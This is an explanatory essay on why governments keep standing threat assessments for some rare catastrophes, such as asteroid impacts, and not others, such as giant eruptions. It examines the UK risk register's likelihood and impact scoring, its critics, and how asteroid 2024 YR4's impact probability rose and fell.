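# Why governments keep standing threat assessments for some rare catastrophes and not for others

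## What a standing threat assessment is

A standing threat assessment is an official judgement of a danger, which a public body must renew at regular intervals. The United States intelligence agencies publish one every year, the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA). The latest is the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out in July. The officials who write these documents return to the same dangers whether or not anything has happened lately, while other dangers, some of them worse, have had one report or none.

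Standing threat assessments cover asteroids and volcanoes unevenly. According to NASA's *Asteroid Watch*, the Center for Near Earth Object Studies calculates the orbits of all known near-Earth asteroids and comets, and its Sentry system continually searches for possible future impacts. The center knows of no significant threat for the next hundred years or more.

No comparable watch exists for giant eruptions. Mike Cassidy of the University of Birmingham wrote in late 2025, in Live Science's *The world's 'hidden' volcanoes pose the greatest risk for global crisis*, that scientists have no global system to anticipate the largest eruptions, and that fewer than half of active volcanoes have any monitoring. He and Lara Mani of the University of Cambridge put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next century at one in six, in research that the University of Birmingham's *Risk of volcano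 catastrophe ‘a roll of the dice’, say experts* summarised in 2022. The last eruption of that size, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about a degree. Mani said such an eruption would have similar effects on climate to the impact of an asteroid one kilometre wide, but is hundreds of times more likely. She and Cassidy both campaign for more spending on volcanoes, which may influence their view that the present level is "reckless". Their estimate of frequency is better supported, since it comes from traces of sulphur in ancient ice.

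### Five features

A threat assessment is fully "standing" if it is repeated on a regular cycle, has a named owner, uses a fixed method, goes to someone with the power to act, and is linked to plans or funding. Few official documents meet all five criteria, and they differ in which ones they miss.

For the ATA, Congress wrote three of the features into law: the cycle, the owner and the reader. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to report on worldwide threats to the intelligence and armed services committees of Congress by the first Monday in February each year, and to testify in open session if they ask. The statute doesn't specify a method, only that the report give the agencies' assessment of threats to national security. Director Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2026 edition on 18 March, about six weeks after the statutory date,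 and said that it followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). A danger can therefore move up or down in the ATA because an administration's priorities have changed, even if the danger hasn't. The section of the law that requires the report doesn't oblige anyone to make plans based on it.

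The British system is stronger on those two points. Officials score every risk on common scales of likelihood and impact, and panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies then challenge the scores, according to the Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each risk in the NSRA has a lead department, the ministry answerable for it, and the UK Government states in its resilience action plan that it plans for each risk through that department. Since July 2024 a single committee of ministers has overseen the work, as the UK Government reported in its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. The system is weak on its update cycle, since the Cabinet Office promises updates only "at appropriate intervals", which in recent years has meant editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

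The US Geological Survey (USGS) has perhaps the most explicit method. Its *Which U.S. volcanoes pose a threat* (2018) describes how geologists scored each American volcano on 24 factors, 15 for the hazard (such as explosiveness and the time between eruptions) and 9 for exposure (such as the number of people living within 30 kilometres). They then sorted 161 volcanoes into five threat categories, with 18 in the highest. An explicit method lets later readers see why an entry changed. Some volcanoes, for instance, left the list because better dating had found no eruption in the past 11,000 years. But the USGS promises reassessment only "periodically", and the second edition came thirteen years after the first.

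Several other kinds of document look like standing assessments, and officials sometimes group them together. A one-off report answers a question once, with no requirement to revisit it. This makes first editions hard to classify. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) says that nobody had previously made an overarching comparison of the health risks the agency must consider. The document covers the next five years, but it will become a standing assessment only if a second edition follows.

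A forecast estimates whether something will happen, or how a danger will change, within a given period. John Ewert, the lead author of the volcano assessment, said that his ranking "is not a list of which volcano will erupt next". A warning concerns an event that may be close. NASA runs a separate system, Scout, to check newly detected objects for impacts that could be imminent. An emergency plan sets out who will do what once the event has come. A government can have either an assessment or a plan without the other, and American law treats them separately. One section of the U.S. Code requires an assessment of catastrophic risks, and the next requires a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, on the assumption that power, transport and communications may have failed and that local governments can barely function.

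### Hazards, threats and expected loss

In the phrase "standing threat assessment", "threat" includes hazards, which are dangers without malicious intent, such as eruptions and solar storms. In the strict sense, a threat comes from someone who means harm, and the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* similarly distinguishes "malicious" from "non-malicious" risks. American usage is looser. For example, the USGS publishes a "volcanic threat assessment", and Congress counts asteroids among "threats".

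British officials also separate acute risks from chronic ones. An acute risk is a distinct event that calls for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk builds over years and wears down the economy, security or way of life. The Cabinet Office's examples are climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence (AI). The register deals mainly with acute risks. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first assessment of chronic risks, covers 26 of them and uses a different method.

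Likelihood is the chance that an event occurs within a stated period, so the same danger can seem pressing or remote depending on the period chosen. The ice record suggests that a magnitude 7 eruption occurs somewhere in the world about once every 625 years. If the chance is the same every year, the chance over a century is 1 − (624/625)^100, or about 15 percent, close to the one in six that Mani and Cassidy give. Over five years, the period that the Cabinet Office uses for non-malicious risks, it is 0.8 percent.

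Impact is the scale of the harm if the event does occur, in deaths, money, lost services or damage to the environment. The simplest way to combine likelihood and impact is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × harm

Suppose one danger has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, which is an expected loss of 10 deaths a year. Another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. Its expected loss is 100 deaths a year, ten times as high, although no government is likely ever to see it happen. A full calculation would add up probability times deaths for every size of event, from mild to extreme. If a giant eruption and a one-kilometre asteroid would do similar harm and the eruption is hundreds of times more likely, its expected loss is also hundreds of times greater. Expected loss alone can therefore hardly explain why governments watch for asteroids.

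Expected loss does not determine how often a government should reassess a risk, either. Reassessment is worthwhile when the answer may have changed. The Cabinet Office assesses malicious risks over two years instead of five because, it says, they can change much more quickly. Assessments of giant eruptions can also become outdated, because the harm an eruption could do has grown a great deal even though the frequency of eruptions barely changes within a human lifetime. The world has eight times the population it had in 1815 and over forty times the trade.

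### The definitions in American law

Congress defined existential risk and global catastrophic risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Extinction would qualify as both, but a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one.

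A third definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats", is broader. It includes anything that could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, even if civilisation as a whole survived. Congress's examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and collisions with asteroids or comets. They also include dangers from emerging technologies, whether or not anyone intends harm.

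None of these definitions contains a number, so the people who apply them have to decide how much harm is enough. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. showed why that decision matters in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), where he reviewed the first assessment under the act. He reported that the assessment found no accepted threshold for a catastrophic health risk from climate change. It cited one proposal, the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people worldwide, and found no published study that suggested a single event on that scale. The discussion might have gone differently with a threshold of 100 million deaths.

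### Who assesses what

The table lists the main bodies that assess eight dangers, mostly in Britain and the United States. It leaves out the assessment under the 2022 act, which covers asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. The Department of Homeland Security must repeat that assessment every ten years. Severe space weather, meaning solar activity strong enough to disrupt flights, electricity supplies and satellites, has been in the British register since 2011. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that in 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5 to 25 percent.

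| Danger | Main assessor | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | NASA | Continuously |
| Large eruption | USGS, for American volcanoes only | 2005 and 2018 |
| Severe space weather | Cabinet Office | Each edition of the NRR |
| Pandemic | Cabinet Office; UKHSA | Each edition of the NRR; one UKHSA assessment so far |
| Biological attack | ODNI; Cabinet Office | Yearly; each edition of the NRR |
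| Nuclear attack | ODNI | Yearly |
| Reactor accident | Plant operators, under a national regulator | Full safety review about every ten years in Britain and the European Union |
| AI | ODNI, as one topic among many; UK Government, as a chronic risk | Yearly; one chronic risk analysis so far |

An intelligence agency's annual report on China's progress in AI is quite different from an estimate of the chance of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next NRR would include loss-of-control scenarios. The security minister, Jarvis (2026), answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

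### Five candidate explanations

Perhaps the simplest explanation of the pattern is that governments assess what has happened before. Officials themselves tend to believe this. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews held in 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who had worked on AI or biotechnology policy, several of whom described governance as reactive. One adviser said that the United States changed its thinking about threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared, months before Covid-19 spread, that the same would happen with pandemics. The sample was small and the researchers found it through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what insiders think than of how governments behave. The asteroid watch also fits this explanation poorly, since no asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, while the eruption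 of 1815 is well documented.

A second possible explanation, that governments assess dangers whose probability someone can calculate, fits asteroids and volcanoes but not nuclear weapons. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead and refine it with each new observation. Volcanologists have only an average worldwide eruption rate and a short list of candidate volcanoes. Nobody can calculate the chance of a nuclear attack the way astronomers can for an asteroid impact, yet intelligence agencies report on nuclear weapons every year.

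Having an agency responsible for a danger may matter more than either. NASA has had a Planetary Defense Coordination Office since 2016, and its staff have a professional reason to keep asking about asteroids. The USGS is responsible for monitoring American volcanoes, and countries such as Italy, Japan and Indonesia have agencies for their own, but no global system yet covers the largest eruptions. The causation may also run the other way, because a government may create an office for a danger it already takes seriously.

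Governments may also be more likely to keep standing assessments of threats that come from an enemy. States maintain large intelligence services to watch other states and armed groups, and those services routinely produce assessments. Part of their work is discovering intentions, which natural hazards such as volcanoes don't have. If so, we would expect biological attack to receive steadier attention than natural pandemics, even where a natural pandemic is more likely.

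Finally, a law may require the assessment, as it does for the ATA. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, a civil servant in an international body, said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to the mandates that member states give them and have little incentive to look at risk otherwise. This still leaves the question of why legislators passed the law, and luck may be a large part of the answer. Another interviewee described helping a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which steered a significant sum towards research on catastrophic risk. The interviewee said that the member of Congress the aide worked for did not really care about the subject.

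## How a national risk register scores a rare catastrophe

A danger can have an owner, a place in law and a regular review, and still get little attention because of how officials score it. In Britain, every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) goes through the same process. The Cabinet Office listed 95 risks in the 2026 public register, including eight linked scenarios. A nationwide power failure is a useful example because the Cabinet Office rates it both unlikely and catastrophic.

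### From department to matrix

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee report, sets out the steps. Each department identifies dangers in its own field and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each, with help from other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. For example, the Cabinet Office expects that a total power failure would immediately cut off electricity to everyone without a backup generator, and that water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would fail soon afterwards. For the register's 2026 edition, officials also drew on the 2025 voltage surge that cut off power across Spain and Portugal.

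The Cabinet Office defines the scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". The Lords committee called it a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Officials therefore decide which extreme outcomes to exclude before they score anything.

In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, sent to the committee from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Sam Hilton argued that planners had chosen scenarios partly according to what the government could reasonably prepare for. Hilton cited the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that planners had thought a bird flu with a 60 percent death rate "almost unpreparable for" and had used the 1918 influenza instead. Choosing scenarios this way is sensible for a hospital's plan, but it is a poor basis for measuring how bad a risk is or comparing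 it with others. According to Hilton, the financial crisis in the 2020 register was about 10 times less likely and 10,000 times less harmful than the one in other government estimates.

The Cabinet Office then assembles groups of experts to challenge the scenario. After they have done so, the department fills in a template with its estimates of likelihood and impact and a description of the uncertainty. The department's chief scientific adviser reviews the template. The government's chief scientific adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees of officials and ministers then review and sign off the whole collection. The power failure then appears as a dot on the matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

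The department that owns a risk also estimates it. Hilton reported a concern, which civil servants shared in interviews, that departments might overstate or understate a risk to affect its priority. The panels are supposed to correct for this by challenging the estimates, but the departments remain responsible for them. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 register, the panels' job includes finding inconsistencies in the scores and areas of uncertainty.

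### The likelihood scale

The likelihood score rests on the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for hazards and two for malicious risks. If an event has the same chance p every year, its chance over T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

This formula converts the bands in the 2026 guide into yearly chances. The last two columns of the table are rounded.

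| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, hazards (5 years) | Yearly chance, malicious risks (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1 in 18 | Over 1 in 7.5 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7.5 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1 in 2,500 | Under 1 in 1,000 |

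Every hazard rarer than about once in 2,500 years therefore gets the lowest score, whether it is a once-in-3,000-year event or a once-in-90,000-year one.

The two periods also make hazards and attacks harder to compare than they look. If a hazard and an attack each have a 1 in 1,500 chance every year, the hazard has a 0.33 percent chance over five years and scores 2, while the attack has a 0.13 percent chance over two years and scores 1. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) nevertheless says the shared scale allows like-for-like comparison. Officials also calculate the likelihood of attacks by a different method, weighing intent, capability and vulnerability. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned the Lords committee that this difference could skew planning and funding.

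The likelihood bands used to be wider. The Lords committee reported in 2021 that each score stood for a tenfold increase, while the method published with the 2023 register uses fivefold steps. From the same top threshold of 25 percent, tenfold steps would put the edge of the bottom band at 0.025 percent over five years, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year. Fivefold steps distinguish more finely among fairly likely risks but put more of the rare ones in the bottom band.

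### The impact scale

Officials score impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They then combine the seven scores into one. The 2026 guide attaches a label to this combined score. The 2025 register gives example figures.

| Score | Label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
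| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top category, 5, has no upper limit, and in the 2025 register a pandemic and a civil nuclear accident both score 5. Hilton pointed out that Covid-19 would have reached 7 or 8 if the scale continued in the same pattern. The thresholds for deaths rise fivefold with each category, so an event that killed 10 million people would score 10 for deaths on this extended scale.

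Departments also focus on harm within Britain, even when the event happens elsewhere. That is natural for a national register, but it means most of the harm from a global catastrophe hardly affects the score.

The overall score also depends on how officials combine the seven scores. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that they were averaged and that the result was not meaningful. An event that scored 5 for welfare, 5 for the economy and 2 for everything else would average just under 3, which counts as moderate. The 2026 guide says the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which suggests that officials no longer use a plain average, but it gives no formula.

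### Two events on the matrix

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people in Britain, and a lesser disaster has a 1 in 20 chance each year of killing 1,000. The impact scores are based on deaths alone.

| | Rare catastrophe | Lesser disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance over five years | 0.05% | 22.6% |
| Likelihood score | 1 | 4 |
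| Impact score | 5 | 4 |

The catastrophe has 20 times the expected loss of the more likely risk, but the matrix places it one step higher in impact and three steps lower in likelihood. If each step meant a factor of five, as the scales imply, the catastrophe would have 5 times the impact and 1/125 of the likelihood, and therefore 1/25 of the expected loss. Someone who read the matrix this way would underestimate its relative expected loss by a factor of 500.

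The cap on impact causes nearly all of the error. The catastrophe kills 10,000 times as many people, but the matrix shows a factor of 5, which understates the difference 2,000-fold. The catastrophe is also 500 times less likely each year, but the bottom likelihood band reduces this to a factor of 125, making it look four times as likely as it is. Adding likelihood bands at the bottom without adding impact bands at the top would make the matrix more misleading about this pair of events.

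The matrix does harm mainly when people use it to set priorities, and Vallance cautioned decision makers against judging from it how much attention a risk deserves. But the government has long ranked risks by likelihood and impact together. In the original NSRA of 2010, officials gave the greatest weight to risks that were both more likely and more harmful, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*. The 2026 guide also uses both likelihood and impact to select the country's "most significant risks". The power failure is on that list despite its low likelihood, so a low likelihood score doesn't always lead to neglect. But officials can picture a power failure in detail, and Spain and Portugal had just had one.

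### Rules that keep a risk out

A risk has to enter the assessment before officials can score it, and the rules for entry have changed several times. The 2010 NSRA used a 20-year horizon. The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* used a five-year horizon for attackers' capability. According to Hilton, officials cut the NSRA's horizon from five years to two in 2019 and removed much of its longer-term thinking. The assessment completed in 2022 restored the five-year horizon for hazards but kept two years for malicious risks, and the 2026 guide uses the same periods.

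For a steady hazard such as an eruption, a shorter horizon lowers the probability but doesn't change how the hazard ranks against other steady hazards. The horizon matters much more for a growing danger. One with almost no chance of happening within five years but a 20 percent chance within fifteen would score 1 or be left off the register, even though preparation might need to start now. Hilton's example was disinformation, which officials added to the register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on telephone masts.

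Officials have also required a minimum probability for including a risk. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) generally required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. The guidance mentions a two-year horizon, so it probably belongs to the 2019 assessment. Hilton described the same minimum in February 2021, adding that officials considered rarer risks while preparing the assessment but left them out of the document.

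It is unclear whether the floor still applies. The published methods for the 2023 and 2025 registers don't mention one. The 2025 register refers to a threshold for inclusion, but describes it only as a substantial effect on the country's safety, security or critical systems. The full NSRA, which is classified, may still use the floor.

A floor based only on probability ignores expected loss. An event with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing 30 million people has an expected loss of 150 deaths a year, but it would fall below the floor. The once-in-20-year disaster in the table above would pass easily, although its expected loss is a third as large.

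However, this rule can't explain why giant eruptions get so little coverage. A magnitude 7 eruption happens about once in 625 years, which makes it 160 times as likely as the rule's minimum. Its 0.8 percent chance over five years would give it a likelihood score of 2. The 2025 register includes volcanic eruptions but scores their impact at only 3. Officials must have had a much milder eruption in mind, or expected most of the harm to fall outside Britain. The choice of scenario seems to have mattered more here than any rule about probability.

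Both the floor and the bands require a probability, but for many rare events the evidence is too thin to provide a reliable one. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives the example of a river with 50 to 100 years of flow records, which allow only a very uncertain estimate of the once-in-1,000-year flood. The Lords committee found that estimates of likelihood in the NSRA could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If the true yearly chance of a hazard lies anywhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000, for instance, its score could be 3, 2 or 1. Officials give each score a confidence rating, and lines extending from the dot on the register show the range. It is harder to allow for uncertainty at the floor, because a risk is either in the document or out of it. Hilton objected that assessors had to exclude risks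 based on "extremely speculative" estimates.

Under the guidance that the Covid-19 Inquiry published, an attack could qualify for inclusion without a probability figure if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. There was no equivalent rule for hazards without a reliable probability. This gives some support to two of the explanations for the uneven pattern of assessment: that governments favour dangers whose probability someone can calculate, and that they make an exception for enemies.

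### The case for a limited list

The government has never claimed that the NSRA covers every danger, and it has a reasonable defence for leaving some out. According to the 2025 register, the aim is to give a representative set of risks from which planners can identify the consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of critical services. A hospital, for example, can use the same backup generators whatever caused a power cut. On this view, nobody needs a separate entry for each rare event, or a precise probability for it.

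The defence is good for rare events with consequences of a familiar size but weaker for the largest ones. As the Lords committee explained, officials compile the common consequences of the risks in the NSRA, with their maximum plausible scale and duration, into a set of planning assumptions. If the NSRA omits the most extreme scenarios, or officials scale them down, everyone plans for a lower maximum, and the generators may have fuel for days when the country needs them for months.

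### The critics and the government's changes

The Lords committee, which had read a version of the classified assessment, concluded that the NSRA did not suit chronic risks or risks with low likelihood and high impact. It thought the matrix might mislead and create false confidence. The government formally replied in March 2022 with *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The Royal Academy of Engineering separately reviewed the method, after ministers had promised a review in 2021, and the Emergency Planning College's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023) passed on the review's lessons to emergency planners. Officials have since changed much, though it is hard to tell which critic prompted which change.

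The clearest change was to the time horizon. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Cabinet Office team behind the NSRA, had defended the two-year period by saying that officials could give a more nuanced account of the near future. Vallance disagreed, saying, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee recommended five years for every risk, and a further assessment over 15 years for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks and the most serious ones. The UK Government adopted the five-year period for hazards and a separate analysis for chronic risks, which it describes as covering the medium to long term. The 2026 guide contains no 15-year assessment of unlikely but acute catastrophes, although the short horizon had been one of several obstacles to assessing them.

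Three current or former chief scientific advisers told the Lords that one scenario per risk was not enough, and the Covid-19 Inquiry later repeated the criticism. The government has partly addressed it. In the 2025 register, it promises "multiple and varied scenarios" and gives a risk more than one entry if the versions differ greatly in impact or in the planning they need. For example, national and regional electricity failures have separate entries.

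The committee also complained that the NSRA treated risks one at a time, although one emergency can set off others. Jarvis (2026) said in *National Security*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that officials encourage policy makers to identify linked and compound risks at every update. Departments must now also show how chronic risks, such as climate change, make acute ones worse. The committee had gone further and asked for worked scenarios of cascading failure, based on computer models of how infrastructure systems depend on each other. One of its witnesses, the engineer Jim Hall, reported that 40 percent of the electricity failures his team had tested caused failures in other systems.

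The published register still uses a single matrix, which plots impact against likelihood. The committee had recommended adding a second that would plot impact against vulnerability, meaning how badly prepared the country is. This would be useful for a rare catastrophe, because nobody would need to estimate its likelihood to see that the country couldn't cope with it.

Several witnesses wanted the NSRA to become a live document, and officials now reassess each risk when they think it necessary instead of reassessing all of them every two years. Gideon Henderson, the chief scientific adviser at the environment department, had supported continuous assessment but warned that without a regular deadline nothing forces action. The present system is faster but puts less pressure on officials to revisit each risk. That is probably worthwhile for cyber attacks but riskier for a rare hazard, because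 there may be no new event to prompt a reassessment.

The committee's complaint that the NSRA, with about 130 risks in 2019, was too long to be useful has had the least effect. The public register grew from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2025. In 2026 the government added seven more, including interference in the democratic process (Defence Online, 2026). Some of the growth probably reflects greater openness, since the classified list was already much longer than the public one in 2020.

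David Blagden, an academic critic of the NSRA, gave the committee another explanation. He said officials add entries or broaden the categories because they don't want to be proved wrong. Blagden accepts that weighing severity against likelihood is a useful rule of thumb, but he thinks the British exercise is flawed. If he is right about the motive, officials will tend to add dangers that someone could blame them for missing. A cyber attack on a water company fits that description better than a catastrophe that nobody alive has seen.

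### An alternative used in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland

Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of a system by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn, which the Lords committee recommended to the government. Renn judges a risk on nine indicators, including probability, damage, uncertainty, whether the damage is reversible, how long it lasts, and how long it takes to appear. He then sorts risks into six classes, with names from Greek myth, according to how governments need to manage them.

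Two of Renn's classes separate risks that the British matrix can put in the same cell. The "sword of Damocles" class holds risks with high impact and low probability, such as an accident at a large chemical plant. The "Cyclops" class holds risks with high impact and very uncertain probability, and Renn's examples are floods and earthquakes. A British department would have to choose a likelihood band for either kind, and a reader might mistake a guess for a measurement. In Renn's system, the uncertainty is a reason to handle a risk differently, perhaps with more monitoring or with plans that are easy to change.

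A minister can't tell from Renn's classes which of two risks in different classes should get the money. A matrix does provide an answer, though sometimes the wrong one. The committee seems to have seen this, since it wanted to keep the likelihood matrix alongside the classes. The 2025 register instead grouped its risks under nine themes, such as terrorism, cyber, and natural and environmental hazards.

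The United States' *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, in a 2015 working draft, looked five years ahead and set a threshold of national importance for inclusion, like Britain's. Switzerland has done more than Britain to address the problem of departments estimating their own risks. As Hilton told the Lords, the Swiss government sends its whole assessment to a research centre, the Paul Scherrer Institute, for an independent second opinion.

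## Why asteroids have a permanent watch and giant eruptions have less

Computing centres in California and Italy recalculate the chance of an asteroid impact whenever new observations arrive. The likelihood scores in national risk registers, by contrast, are judgements that officials may leave unchanged for years. Nobody continually recalculates the chance of an eruption large enough to cool the whole planet, although such eruptions happen far more often than impacts with similar effects. Neither hazard involves an enemy, and neither has caused a global catastrophe in living memory, so hostile intent and recent experience can't explain the difference.

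### How Congress and NASA built the watch

In 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and a few left scars larger than Earth in its atmosphere. According to the magazine Astronomy (2025), the collision alerted Congress and NASA to the danger of impacts. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to find, within ten years, 90 percent of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) more than one kilometre wide. An impact by an object that size could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200 such asteroids, roughly a fifth of the total.

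In 2005, Congress set NASA a second goal, to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, as *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* (2025) recounts. An asteroid that size could devastate a region. In 2004, astronomers had briefly given Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, an almost 3 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2029. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) report in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* that the alert lasted only a few days, until astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken before its discovery.

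In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, blowing out windows and injuring more than 1,000 people. It was far too small to count towards either of NASA's goals, so NASA could have met both and still not detected it in advance.

NASA's Office of Inspector General, its internal auditor, examined the asteroid search the following year. It found one executive in charge of a loose collection of research projects and recommended a formal programme. Officials used that recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, according to the inspector general's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The explosion may also have contributed to the decision.

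The office is small for its responsibilities. It has averaged the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff, and in May 2025 only one full-time civil servant oversaw it. Its budget was $135.5 million in the 2023 financial year, and the programme that pays for telescope searches and orbit calculations had $41 million in 2025. Funding for its largest project, a space telescope called NEO Surveyor, has been unsteady. NASA projected that the telescope would need $174.2 million in 2023 but provided $90 million. Funding constraints raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028.

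### From a point of light to a probability

Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how the watch works. A half-metre telescope in Chile recorded it on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. The telescope's team reported its position to the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world. The center included it in a public list of unconfirmed objects, which led astronomers to look for it within hours using telescopes in Arizona, Australia and Japan.

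Each observation gives the asteroid's direction in the sky at a known moment, measured against catalogued stars. Software then finds the orbit that best fits all the observations, along with the range of other orbits consistent with the measurement errors. It projects these orbits forward and calculates the impact probability, which is the share of them that hit Earth, giving more weight to those that fit the observations better.

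*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reviews the episode for NASA and gives the estimates up to the peak. The later figures come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and Sky at Night Magazine.

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
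| 28 January | 1.2% |
| Early February | 1.9% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

Three centres calculate these probabilities independently: NASA's, the European Space Agency's (ESA) and an Italian one called NEODyS. At the peak, their estimates were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 percent, respectively. The estimates differed because each team judges the reliability of observations in its own way.

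The rise and sudden fall look odd, but they are normal for an asteroid that is going to come close and miss. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for the Moon, which 2024 YR4 also had a chance of hitting on the same day in 2032. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the necessary numbers. They measure where the asteroid will cross a line that has Earth at zero. After the 2025 observations, the best estimate was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it crossed between −260,500 and −257,870 km. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of that is

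P = Φ((b − m)/σ) − Φ((a − m)/σ)

where m is the best estimate, σ is the standard deviation, a and b are the edges of the danger zone, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is 4.2 percent, which agrees with the 4 percent that astronomers published. The next table keeps the best estimate where it was and shrinks only the uncertainty.

| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
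|---|---|
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 11,500 km | 6.3% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

Better observations at first concentrate the probability into a shorter stretch of the line, so the share inside the danger zone rises. Once the uncertainty is small enough to exclude the zone, the chance falls sharply. In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope reduced the standard deviation to 720 km and moved the best estimate to −280,610 km, about 28 standard deviations from the nearest edge. The new orbit also ruled out any impact with Earth for the next hundred years. Astronomers expected this pattern. On 22 January 2025, Paul Chodas of NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies said the chance of hitting Earth could reach 4 or 5 percent before, he hoped, dropping to zero.

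Astronomers use an asteroid's size and its chance of hitting Earth to give it a public rating on the Torino scale. The scale runs from 0, for no chance of impact, to 10, for a certain impact likely to devastate the planet, according to The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* Asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in late January, when its chance of impact passed 1 percent. Astronomers then estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to cause local destruction.

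When an object wider than 10 metres has a 1 percent chance of impact, NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other agencies, and the International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, must warn the United Nations. On 29 January, the network issued its first such warning outside an exercise. On 5 February, an advisory group of space agencies decided to wait before planning a mission, because astronomers could keep observing the asteroid until April or May. A likelihood score of 3 in the National Risk Register does not require officials to take any comparable action.

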